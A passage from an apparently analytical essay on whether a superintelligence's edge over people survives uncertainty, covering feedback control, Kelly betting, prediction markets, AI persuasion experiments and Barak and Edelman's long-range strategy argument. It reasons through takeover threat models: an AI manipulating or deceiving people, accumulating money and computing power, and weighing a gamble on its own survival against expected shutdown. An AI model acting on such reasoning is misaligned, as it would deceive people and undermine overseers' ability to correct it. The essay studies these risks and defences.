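The atmosphere is a harder test because nobody can forecast a day's weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried to weaken a simulated cyclone using forecasts of only the next hour.

Every hour, the controller received only imperfect measurements of the simulated storm. It then ran 100 slightly different forecasts and calculated which small changes would bring the storm closer to a target. The only change it could make was to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. It ran for 72 hours, and the target was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, since higher pressure means a weaker storm.

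The storm weakened in every test except the one that confined the changes to the smallest areas. Changes worked best about 250 kilometres from the centre, where drier air weakened the thunderstorms around the eye. The controller could succeed by treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas ocean cooling had required about 100,000 in an earlier study.

The changes required were still large. The controller had to cut evaporation from the sea by roughly 25–50% within the treated areas, and the areas that needed treatment changed from hour to hour. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that their method is practical. They mention chemical films that can reduce evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well these would work on a stormy ocean.

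A superintelligence with the same aircraft and chemicals would face the same obstacle. It might find more effective places to intervene, but it would need much better equipment to weaken the storm. The experiment does suggest that the two-week limit on forecasts would not prevent it from controlling a storm, because a controller that keeps checking the storm needs to forecast only as far as its next correction.

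### How fast people and machines can respond

The time between corrections depends on how quickly an agent can sense and respond. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, measured this in a sport where people and machines can fly the same kind of aircraft. Their autonomous drone, Swift, responded to what it sensed within 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots took 220 on average. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 220.

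A delay does more harm when errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every tenth of a second, it grows by a factor of 1.3 before Swift responds and 4.6 before a person does. The person then needs a much larger correction, which the drone may not be able to make.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Besides reacting faster, it took tighter turns, possibly because it planned further ahead than the pilots, who think about one gate ahead. Eight of its ten losses involved collisions, and the other two came from flying more slowly than its opponent. The pilots could continue after a crash if their drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do, and they coped better with changes in lighting.

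Machines have since improved. An autonomous drone won a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi and beat three human former world champions (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*; Adrien, 2026, *À 100 km/h, un drone FPV autonome bat des champions humains*).

People can also attend to only a limited amount at once. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only differences that affect the task. For typing, it counts which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

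The data-rate theorem implies that a person limited to 10 bits per second could steady at most four separate systems whose errors grow fivefold each second. A machine that could use a million bits per second could steady about 430,000. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the human figure, objecting that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. The child with the broom relies mostly on unconscious control, while someone managing a power grid or a military campaign relies more on deliberate thought.

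In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where speed matters, as in a nuclear reactor, people build simple automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. This is a good answer for reactors, because engineers understand the physics well enough to design the tools in advance. It is less convincing against an intelligent opponent, who can look for situations the designers did not foresee.

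### Reserves as a substitute for foresight

An agent can also prepare for several possible futures without knowing which one will occur. In the paging problem, where a computer must decide which pages to keep in its fast memory, Sleator and Tarjan proved how much extra memory can make up for not knowing the future. If the online agent has room for k pages and the clairvoyant has room for only h, the competitive ratio of the least-recently-used rule is

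k/(k − h + 1)

This follows from dividing the requests into stretches in which the online agent has k faults. The rule can fault this often only if the program requests at least k different pages besides the one it used just before the stretch. When the stretch begins, the clairvoyant's memory holds that page and at most h − 1 others, so even with perfect foresight the clairvoyant must fetch at least k − (h − 1) pages.

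| Online agent's memory | Clairvoyant's memory | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pages | 100 pages | 100 |
| 110 pages | 100 pages | 10 |
| 150 pages | 100 pages | 2.9 |
| 200 pages | 100 pages | 2.0 |
| 400 pages | 100 pages | 1.3 |

The first ten extra pages improve the guarantee tenfold, and doubling the memory brings the agent within a factor of about two of a clairvoyant agent with the original amount. These are worst-case ratios, so the gain on ordinary requests may be much smaller. Still, they show that spare capacity can sometimes protect an agent from its own ignorance.

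A bakery keeps a reserve when it bakes more bread than it expects to sell. If daily demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, the bakery must bake about 133 loaves to run out on only 5% of days. A rival whose better forecasts halve the uncertainty needs about 116 to do as well. The better forecasts save about 17 loaves a day, and a bakery that can afford those extra loaves loses nothing else by being worse at forecasting.

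Large organisations can do this with proportionally smaller reserves. If a hundred such bakeries kept their own reserves, they would need about 3,300 spare loaves between them. If they shared one reserve and their sales varied independently, they would need only about 330, because busy days at some bakeries would offset quiet days at others. They would lose this advantage if something made every bakery busy on the same day.

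Reserves could therefore let people do nearly as well as a superintelligence in areas where its main advantage was foresight. People now own nearly all the world's factories, land and stockpiles, so they start with far more to spare. They would lose this protection if the superintelligence acquired large reserves too, or if it could choose which shortage to cause. For example, a country that had stored a year's supply of grain in case of a bad harvest would still be vulnerable to an opponent who attacked its water supply.

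### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, the demand for bread has not depended on anyone's forecast, but some forecasts alter what they are meant to predict. For example, if a navigation app forecasts a traffic jam, some drivers take another road and the jam may never form. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, studies forecasts of this kind.

Suppose the app forecasts a delay of f minutes and the actual delay is then 60 − f/2. A forecast of 40 minutes is correct, because it causes a delay of 40 minutes. The app can find this number without a model of how drivers react, by forecasting whatever delay occurred the day before. If it starts at 60, its forecasts move to 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and get steadily closer to 40. If drivers react more strongly, so that the delay is 100 − 1.5f, the correct forecast is still 40, but the same method fails. Starting at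 50, the forecasts move to 25, 62.5 and 6.25, and the errors keep growing.

An agent with influence can also make the world easier to predict. If it raises the chance of an event from 50% to 90%, the lowest expected Brier score it can achieve falls from 0.25 to 0.09, without the agent learning anything new about the world.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring such influence by how much a company could change people's behaviour, averaged over everyone concerned, if it used its algorithm in the most effective way available. Suppose 90% of shoppers use one search engine, and moving a shop from first to second place makes each of them 15 percentage points less likely to visit it. The search engine can then change the average shopper's chance of visiting by at least 13.5 percentage points. If shoppers could easily switch to a rival, its power would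 be much smaller.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a company with little performative power can do no better than learn from existing data and optimise for the world as it is. With a lot of power, it can profit by steering people instead. How much a superintelligence would gain from influence therefore depends partly on how many people rely on it and how easily they could stop.

### Why ordinary regret misleads

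Ordinary regret can mislead when an agent's choices change its later rewards, as in the earlier example of the steady job and the improving one. It can also mislead when others predict what the agent will choose. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure payment of 0.5 and a second option whose value depends on a prediction of the agent. The second option is worth 1 if the agent is going to take the sure payment, and nothing if it is going to choose the second option.

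An agent that takes the sure payment for 100 days earns 50. Its regret, as ordinarily defined, is also 50, because the second option was worth 1 on each of those days. But it would have earned nothing by choosing that option every day. An agent that splits its choices equally has a regret of 25, the lowest possible, but it also earns only 25. For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues object to treating low regret as a requirement of rationality.

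The agent that always takes the sure payment has no policy regret, because policy regret accounts for how the second option's value would have changed if the agent had acted differently.

The same problem could hide a superintelligence's influence over people. If it made all their options worse before they chose, they might pick the best one each time and have no ordinary regret, although they would be much worse off than if it had left them alone.

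### Whether AI can out-persuade people

Persuasion is the most direct form of influence over people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They criticise earlier tests of AI persuasion for requiring too little of people. Some tests only measured whether a person believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others measured whether people would donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many might do anyway.

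The best-known comparison of 2025 also had low stakes. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent. GPT-4 came out ahead in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with the 50% expected if it and the human had been equally persuasive. Without the personal information, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

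Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closer to testing self-interest in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded more often than the humans with both right and wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less as a result.

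These experiments show that more effective persuasion was possible than the human persuaders achieved in short conversations with strangers. They count only weakly against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns trained persuaders. The quiz takers who lost money were also mistaken about the facts and did not knowingly act against their own interests. Talking someone into a wrong answer is easier than persuading a guard to open a door he knows he should keep shut. But an opponent may not need to persuade the guard to act against his own interests if it can deceive him about who is at the door.

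Chaos in the brain offers less protection against manipulation than Heninger and Johnson suggested. A persuader can watch how the person reacts to each remark and choose the next one accordingly, so it doesn't need to predict the whole conversation. A controller can manage a chaotic system in the same way, by correcting it at every step.

### Lost contact and rival controllers

A controller that depends on constant correction is vulnerable to interruptions. *An Analysis on Stabilizability and Reliability Relationship in Wireless Networked Control Systems* (2025) points out that the signal on a wireless link varies at random, so engineers can only calculate the probability that the link carries enough information to keep a system stable.

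Even rare interruptions matter if errors grow quickly. Suppose that an error grows fivefold per step, and that the controller removes it completely unless a message is lost. Each lost message then multiplies the squared error by 25. If messages are lost independently with probability p, the average squared error stays bounded only if 25p is less than 1, so p must be below 4%. At a loss rate of 10%, the controller works well most of the time, but occasionally several losses in a row produce an enormous error.

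If all contact ends, the controller must rely on prediction again, and its influence fades as its forecasts become less accurate. One reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson suggested that if chaos in the mind meant an AI had to keep intervening to maintain its influence, a retreat in nature might be enough to free someone from it. The retreat would not undo lasting actions the person had already taken, such as signing a contract or handing over a password. It would also fail if the AI had left behind something that kept correcting the person, such as a group of committed followers.

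Other agents can also steer in the opposite direction. According to another reply to Heninger and Johnson, a rival who observes and responds faster can cancel a more intelligent agent's interventions, unless those interventions disable the rival. The rival only has to notice and counteract each intervention, so it doesn't need to understand the agent's plan.

How hard a defender must push to cancel an attacker's push depends on how late it responds and how fast disturbances grow. If disturbances don't grow, a defender as strong as the attacker can cancel every push, even if it responds late. If they grow fivefold per step, the defender must push five times as hard as the attacker did if it responds one step late, and 25 times as hard if it responds two steps late. Unstable systems therefore favour whoever acts first, which would usually be a machine rather than a person.

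People can sometimes limit a machine's speed advantage by slowing the system down. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. During a pause, a person who needs several minutes to understand what is happening loses much less to a machine that needs a few milliseconds. But somebody has to build the pause into the system beforehand, and it protects people only while the machine can't switch it off or trade somewhere else.

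## Small advantages repeated many times

A pause in trading removes a machine's advantage in speed, but not any advantage in judgement. Irreducible uncertainty might keep that second advantage small, so that a superintelligence would win, say, only 54% of otherwise even contests with people. How much such an advantage matters depends mostly on how many contests there are.

The win rates of 54% and 62% are illustrative, based on the two ends of the range Alexander imagined for ideal forecasters. Both are conservative, since his figures imply higher rates.

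### How repetition reveals an edge

If one side wins each of n independent contests with probability p, its expected lead in wins over losses is n(2p − 1). The standard deviation of that lead is 2√(np(1 − p)), or about √n when p is close to a half. The lead grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, so the lead is about

(2p − 1)√n

standard deviations above zero. At 54%, that is 0.8 after 100 contests and 2.5 after 1,000.

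| Contests | Chance of being ahead at 54% | Chance of being ahead at 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 62% |
| 10 | 48% | 68% |
| 100 | 76% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |

(The chance dips to 48% because a run of ten contests ends in a tie about a quarter of the time.) Halving the edge quadruples the number of contests needed to be equally sure of a lead. People might not notice that they faced a better opponent until they had lost a lot, just as a single session of poker would reveal little about Pluribus's skill.

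### How much to stake

A bettor with an edge can still go broke. If someone wins 54% of even-money bets, staking everything each time maximizes their average wealth but leaves them only a 0.2% chance of having any money after ten bets. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out what fraction of their wealth such a bettor should stake instead.

A bettor who stakes a fraction f multiplies their wealth by 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss. Over many bets, the logarithm of their wealth therefore grows by an average of

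p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is largest where its slope is zero, which means that p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and so

f = 2p − 1

Putting this stake back into the formula gives a growth rate of

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

For a bettor who wins 54% of even-money bets, the stake that maximizes long-run growth is 8% of wealth. The growth rate is then 0.0032 per bet, which multiplies wealth about 25-fold in 1,000 bets. At a 62% win rate, the best stake is 24%, and wealth grows about 18-fold in only 100 bets.

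Those are typical results, for a bettor with average luck. The next table shows how they change with the stake at 54%.

| Stake | Typical wealth after 1,000 bets | Chance of finishing with a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11 times the start | 97% |
| 8% | 25 times the start | 89% |
| 16% | 0.95 times the start | 49% |
| 24% | 1/24,000 of the start | 10% |

Doubling the best stake, known as the Kelly stake, eliminates all the growth, while halving it gives up some growth for much more safety. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount because they may have overestimated their edge.

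Kelly assumed that the bettor could reinvest the winnings. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. That gambler gains nothing from compounding, so if he won 54% of his bets, he would be only about $80 ahead after 1,000 weeks.

### Growth as information

Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, pictured the edge as a private telegraph wire that carries baseball results to a gambler before the betting closes. If the wire is perfect, the gambler receives one bit per game and can double their money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, the best growth rate, in doublings per bet, equals the number of bits the wire delivers per game. A wire that is right 54% of the time delivers 0.0046 bits per game. Over a thousand games this adds up to 4.6 bits, so the gambler's money grows by a factor of 2^4.6, the same 25-fold growth as before.

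More generally, suppose the true chance of an event is p, the market's price implies m and the bettor believes q. A Kelly bettor's wealth changes by a factor of q/m if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, so the growth rate is

p ln(q/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

If the penalty for a forecast is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the wealth of a bettor who stakes to maximize long-run growth grows at a rate equal to the market's average penalty minus the bettor's. A bettor whose forecasts reach the floor, the lowest average penalty possible with the available information, therefore gains at a rate equal to the gap between the market's penalty and the floor. If prices are already at the floor, even a superintelligence with the same information gains nothing from betting.

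A bettor who follows Kelly's rule also has to be closer to the truth than the market. If the true chance is 54% and the market price is 50%, someone who believes 58% stakes 16% of their money and makes nothing, as in the third row of the table. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) notes that this requirement doesn't apply to people who size their bets in other ways. A trader who believes the chance is 90% when it is really 60% and the price is 50% has a much worse forecast than the market, but would still profit on average from small fixed bets on the right side.

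### Why good forecasters can lose money

Costs can take up most of a small edge. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had AI models bet on a past season of English football at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5.3%. With that margin on an otherwise even bet, a bettor needs to win 52.7% of the time to break even. Someone who wins 54% of the time would multiply their wealth by only 1.4 over 1,000 bets, compared with 25 without the margin.

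Every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average, and several went broke in at least some attempts. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models traded $10,000 each on the prediction market Kalshi for eight weeks and lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where they could choose among far more questions, they lost about 1% on average, though over a shorter period. These early 2026 models had no specialised forecasting tools, so their losses are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could earn.

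The staking rule can matter as much as the forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed one AI system's Polymarket forecasts with different staking rules. Equal stakes lost 11%. Stakes in proportion to the system's estimated edge lost 55%, because its largest estimated edges were often its worst mistakes. A rule that rejected doubtful trades and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount gained 16%. That gain could be luck, since each rule made at most 58 trades, and especially since the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

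Bets can also fail together. If every pair of the 1,000 contests has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the lead more than triples, and the better side's chance of being ahead falls from 99.4% to about 78%. The 1,000 contests are then only as informative as about 91 independent ones, and adding more contests could never raise that figure above 100. A superintelligence that based a thousand investments on one mistaken theory would be making something closer to a single bet.

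### A fund that was right 50.75% of the time

The Medallion fund, which James Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies runs mainly for its own staff, has the best-known record of a small edge. Its returns averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*). After fees, the average was still 35–40%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Robert Mercer, once the firm's co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades.

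If those trades were independent even-money bets sized by Kelly's formula, about 4,500 a year would produce 66% growth. Real trades differ in size and tend to win or lose together, and the fund also borrowed heavily, so the calculation shows only that such a tiny edge could be enough.

The finance professor Bradford Cornell compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who knew every month whether shares would do better than government bills. From 1988 to 2018, that investor would have made 372 correct monthly choices and turned $100 into about $331,000. Medallion had only a slight edge, but it applied that edge in millions of trades, and $100 growing at its rate before fees would have become about $399 million, 1,200 times as much.

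Medallion's profits are also evidence that the error in market prices stayed above the irreducible floor for three decades, although thousands of well-paid professionals were trying to reduce it. It is unclear how much of the profit came from better predictions. Whyte quotes a consultant who compares Medallion to high-frequency trading firms, which succeed partly through better computers and cheaper trades.

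Medallion has been closed to outside investors since 1993 and pays out its profits to stay at about $10 billion, so it never grew as large as its returns would have allowed. The firm's two funds for outsiders use other strategies and earn much lower returns. In 2018 they gained 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76%. In the first ten months of 2026 they gained 12.3% and 22.4%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

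### Running out of people to bet against

Profitable trades run out sooner in small markets. Alexander reports on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the founder of the forecasting company Preseen told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander asked whether the AI could earn the same return on the $2 million, which would bring in more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest.

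Modest foresight would have been enough to make the first $2 million. At Kelly's stakes and without fees, it would take about 3,400 even-money bets for a bettor who wins 54% of the time, or 380 for one who wins 62%, and an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. But exponential growth stops once the best stake is more than anyone will accept. If nobody would bet more than $1,000 at a good price, the bettor who wins 54% of the time would reach that limit once they had $12,500. After that they would earn $80 per bet on average, however rich they were, and would need about 25,000 more bets to reach $2 million, compared with 1,600 if the stakes could keep growing.

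Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that if everyone in a market bets by Kelly's rule, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. As money moves to the better forecasters, their beliefs count for more in the price. A trader who starts with a fraction w of the market's money can multiply it by at most 1/w, because at that point they own everything. Growth slows well before then. If a superintelligence gives an event a 54% chance and everyone else gives it 50%, the price is 52% once the superintelligence owns half the money, and its wealth is growing at only a quarter of the initial rate.

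Trading advantages seem to last longest where there is little money to win. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether election models could have profited by trading against Kalshi's prices. No model could have profited in the presidential contests, which attracted over $200 million. One model clearly could have in contests for individual House of Representatives seats, where the markets were six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's elections.

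Winning traders are also few. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. The successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, so part of their income may be payment for being available to trade. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) separated bets on whether an event would happen from bets on when. It estimated that between 1.4% and 3.8% of regular traders had real skill at betting on when, and almost none at betting on whether.

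Some edges come from inside information, like that from Kelly's private wire. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) that longshot bets on military events won 52% of the time, which suggests that some bettors had inside information. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

People can also refuse to bet against someone who keeps winning. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out that traditional bookmakers often restrict or ban such customers, while Polymarket does not. A superintelligence known to win would soon have few willing opponents, unless it hid its identity or traded through others.

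### Contests that repeat and contests that do not

Outside financial markets, a company that negotiates thousands of contracts a year can also rely on a small advantage in judging prices, although its partners can go elsewhere if they keep doing badly. In research, a laboratory can usually survive failed experiments, and successes can speed up later work. A laboratory whose experiments succeed 54% of the time makes 8% more discoveries than one at 50%. If those extra discoveries make its methods improve by 10.8% a year instead of 10%, its methods will be 44% better than its rival's after fifty years, provided that the rival cannot copy them.

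In hacking, an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and failures have no consequences, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with twice the chance per attempt has an 86% chance. Defenders can't choose whether to be attacked, but they can make failure risky for the attacker. If each attempt also carries a 1% chance that the defenders catch the attacker and shut them out for good, the overall chance of success falls to 9% for the first attacker and 17% for the second.

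Repeated contests also weaken the protection that people get from owning more. Imagine that two sides hold 1,000 tokens between them and that the loser of each contest gives the winner one token, until one side has them all. Let r = (1 − p)/p. The average value of r^(tokens held) stays the same from one contest to the next, which implies that a side starting with k tokens ends up with everything with probability

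(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰⁰)

Suppose two sides stake one token per contest until one side has them all. A side that starts with 10 tokens against 990 has a 1% chance of winning them all if the contests are fair. If it wins 54% of contests, its chance rises to 80%, and starting with 30 of the 1,000 tokens would raise it to 99%. With 10 tokens and the 54% edge, the match would last nearly 10,000 contests on average, so people on the other side would have time to notice they were losing and stop, if they could leave. If the side with the edge started with a single token, it would go broke 85% of the time.

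A decisive war happens once, so a 54% chance of winning it remains a 54% chance. The battles within a war aren't independent, because they share the same weapons, plans and codes, and one broken code could decide hundreds of them. Under Kelly's rule, a gambler never stakes everything on an uncertain outcome. Even with a 99% chance of winning, the gambler keeps back 2% to recover with, which is impossible in an irreversible gamble. A superintelligence that expected many more contests would therefore have good reason to avoid a 54% gamble on its own survival. If it expected people to shut it down soon, it would have much less to lose. Kelly noted that when the game is about to stop, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

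The weaker side, by contrast, does best to settle a conflict in as few contests as possible if it cannot avoid the conflict or improve its odds. Against an opponent who wins 54% of the time, people would finish ahead in a series of 1,000 contests less than 1% of the time, but they would win a single contest for the same total stakes 46% of the time.

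## Long-term strategy, where foresight fades

A small advantage matters most to an agent that can use it thousands of times. The leaders of a company or country also have to choose strategies that take years to play out, and they may get only one attempt. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that extra intelligence would help least with such choices. They added on the website LessWrong that these views were closer to Barak's than Edelman's.

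### Why intelligence might help less at long range

Barak and Edelman classify goals as short-term or long-term by how soon someone can judge the work. An inspector can check a bridge design before construction starts, so designing a bridge is a short-term goal. Planning a company's next ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the plan with confidence until the company has carried it out.

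Forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast, until the best model does no better than a simple rule, as happens with daily weather after about two weeks. Beyond that point, a cleverer forecaster has no advantage. A cleverer forecaster also gains little on very easy questions, which a rule of thumb already gets nearly right. Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to skip both easy "clocklike" questions and impenetrable "cloud-like" ones and work on those in between. They expect AI to gain its largest lead over people in medium-range work, such as engineering.

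Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that can plan over many years. Its rivals would be people with AI programmers, advisers and security tools, each of which does short tasks. Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from people only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than AIs without them in several important fields, which they doubt.

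They also expect long-term skill to be harder to train. Suppose an AI learns only from plans it completes, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It would complete a 100-step plan 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can avoid this problem by returning to the same position and trying another move, which is impossible in the real world.

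### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can follow the reasoning and later check whether market share rose.

The AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the firm follows it to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to sacrificing a queen in chess, where the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. They think such strategies are far less useful in a world full of unpredictable events, and that a sensible board would not trust one blindly.

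An AI chief executive might not need such a strategy to win. One critic estimated that a human executive can read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, from which subordinates have already cut most of the detail. An AI could study every sale and customer record directly, and might notice opportunities that no single person in the company knew enough to see. A human executive's AI tools could do the same, but then the tools would be making most of the decisions.

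A footnote in Barak and Edelman's essay gives a reason to doubt that a human working with an AI would keep improving the results. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since the self-taught program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the people no longer helped. Chess has no chance events, so people might remain useful for longer in business.

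### Test scores of Swedish leaders

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's average scores on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
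| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Leaders score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and judges but mostly earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies pay chief executives so much and still overlook cleverer candidates who would do better.

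The table only weakly supports their claim. Among chief executives, both scores and pay rise with the size of the firm, as we would expect if intelligence helped people run large firms or get promoted. But the heads of the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers. The occupations also select people differently, since future doctors and judges have to pass difficult exams and mayors are elected without one.

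AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful traits, such as charisma, would also explain the scores. Suppose leadership ability is the sum of twelve independent, equally important traits, including intelligence, and firms choose people three standard deviations above average overall. The average intelligence of these leaders would be 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean. This is close to the figure for the heads of large Swedish firms.

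In this model, more intelligence always helps. Someone with average levels of the other eleven traits could match the chosen leaders if their intelligence were 10.4 standard deviations above the mean. No human is that intelligent, but a superintelligence might be. We can't tell from Swedish test scores whether intelligence keeps helping that far beyond the human range.

### A lead that shrinks without disappearing

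AI Impacts also disputes the claim that reaching the best possible performance takes less skill at long range. Finding good rules of thumb for a complicated system, and knowing when to use them, can be very difficult, although each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit at long range. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero.

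Suppose the share of events a person can explain halves with each month they look ahead, while a superintelligence's share halves every two months.

| Months ahead | Share the person explains | Share the superintelligence explains | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 21 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 25% | 19 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 5.9 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 1.6% | 1.5 |

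The superintelligence's lead over the person peaks at two months and is small after a year, much as Barak and Edelman expect. But the superintelligence still explains 64 times as much as the person does then, which could be valuable if the stakes were high.

A forecast's time horizon is also a poor guide to its difficulty. AI Impacts suggests considering how chaotic or complex the system is. Halley could predict a comet's return decades ahead, but nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than a few bounces.

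One reader replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed bounds and settle into a stable long-run pattern, so the effects of any one action eventually fade. But wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time, so a plan that speeds up their growth could have large, lasting effects even if nobody could predict the details.

Barak answered that a fairly simple baseline captures the predictable part of such trends and that the rest is noise over the long run. This is a good answer for forecasting trends, but changing them may take much more skill. Almost anyone can predict that an economy will keep growing at about 2% a year. An agent that found a way to raise the rate to 3% would make the economy 63% larger after fifty years than it would otherwise be.

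### Strategies that need little foresight

A strategist can also revise a plan as events unfold, which is a form of feedback control. A company that reviews its prices every month doesn't need to know what customers will want in ten years.

Keeping options open reduces the need for foresight too. Suppose a car maker must build a factory now, and petrol and electric cars are equally likely to dominate in five years. A factory that can make only one kind earns 100 if the company guesses right and nothing if it guesses wrong, or 50 on average. A factory that can switch between them earns 85 either way. An agent that can design the flexible factory earns 35 more on average without predicting anything better than its rivals.

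Some aims are useful in almost any future. An agent can gather money, allies and computing power before it knows what it will need them for. It could become very powerful this way without making a detailed long-term plan.

Barak and Edelman's best answer is that people with AI tools could also do all these things. Each monthly review or factory design is a short task whose result people can check. An AI that was no better than people at gathering power would be one more ambitious actor in a world that already has many. Barak also expected any AI working on its own for a long time to work in small steps that people could understand, just as a self-driving car would cross a country in many short drives.

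If he is right, the outcome depends mainly on who has the better short-term tools and whether people can rely on theirs. A superintelligence that did each short task a little better could build a large lead over the years, even with no special talent for strategy. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people could verify advice they couldn't have produced themselves. Checking works well for a program that someone can test today, but less well for a merger whose results take years to appear. The mathematical guarantee that a person can nearly match an expert adviser also depends on frequent feedback.

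The division between short-term and long-term jobs is also questionable. A reader commented on Barak's blog that research can take decades, citing Richard Hamilton's outline of a proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of spaces. It was not at all obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many companies think mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If AI comes to dominate science and engineering, as Barak and Edelman think possible, it may therefore already have learned to pursue some long-term programmes.

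### AI agents in charge of simulated businesses

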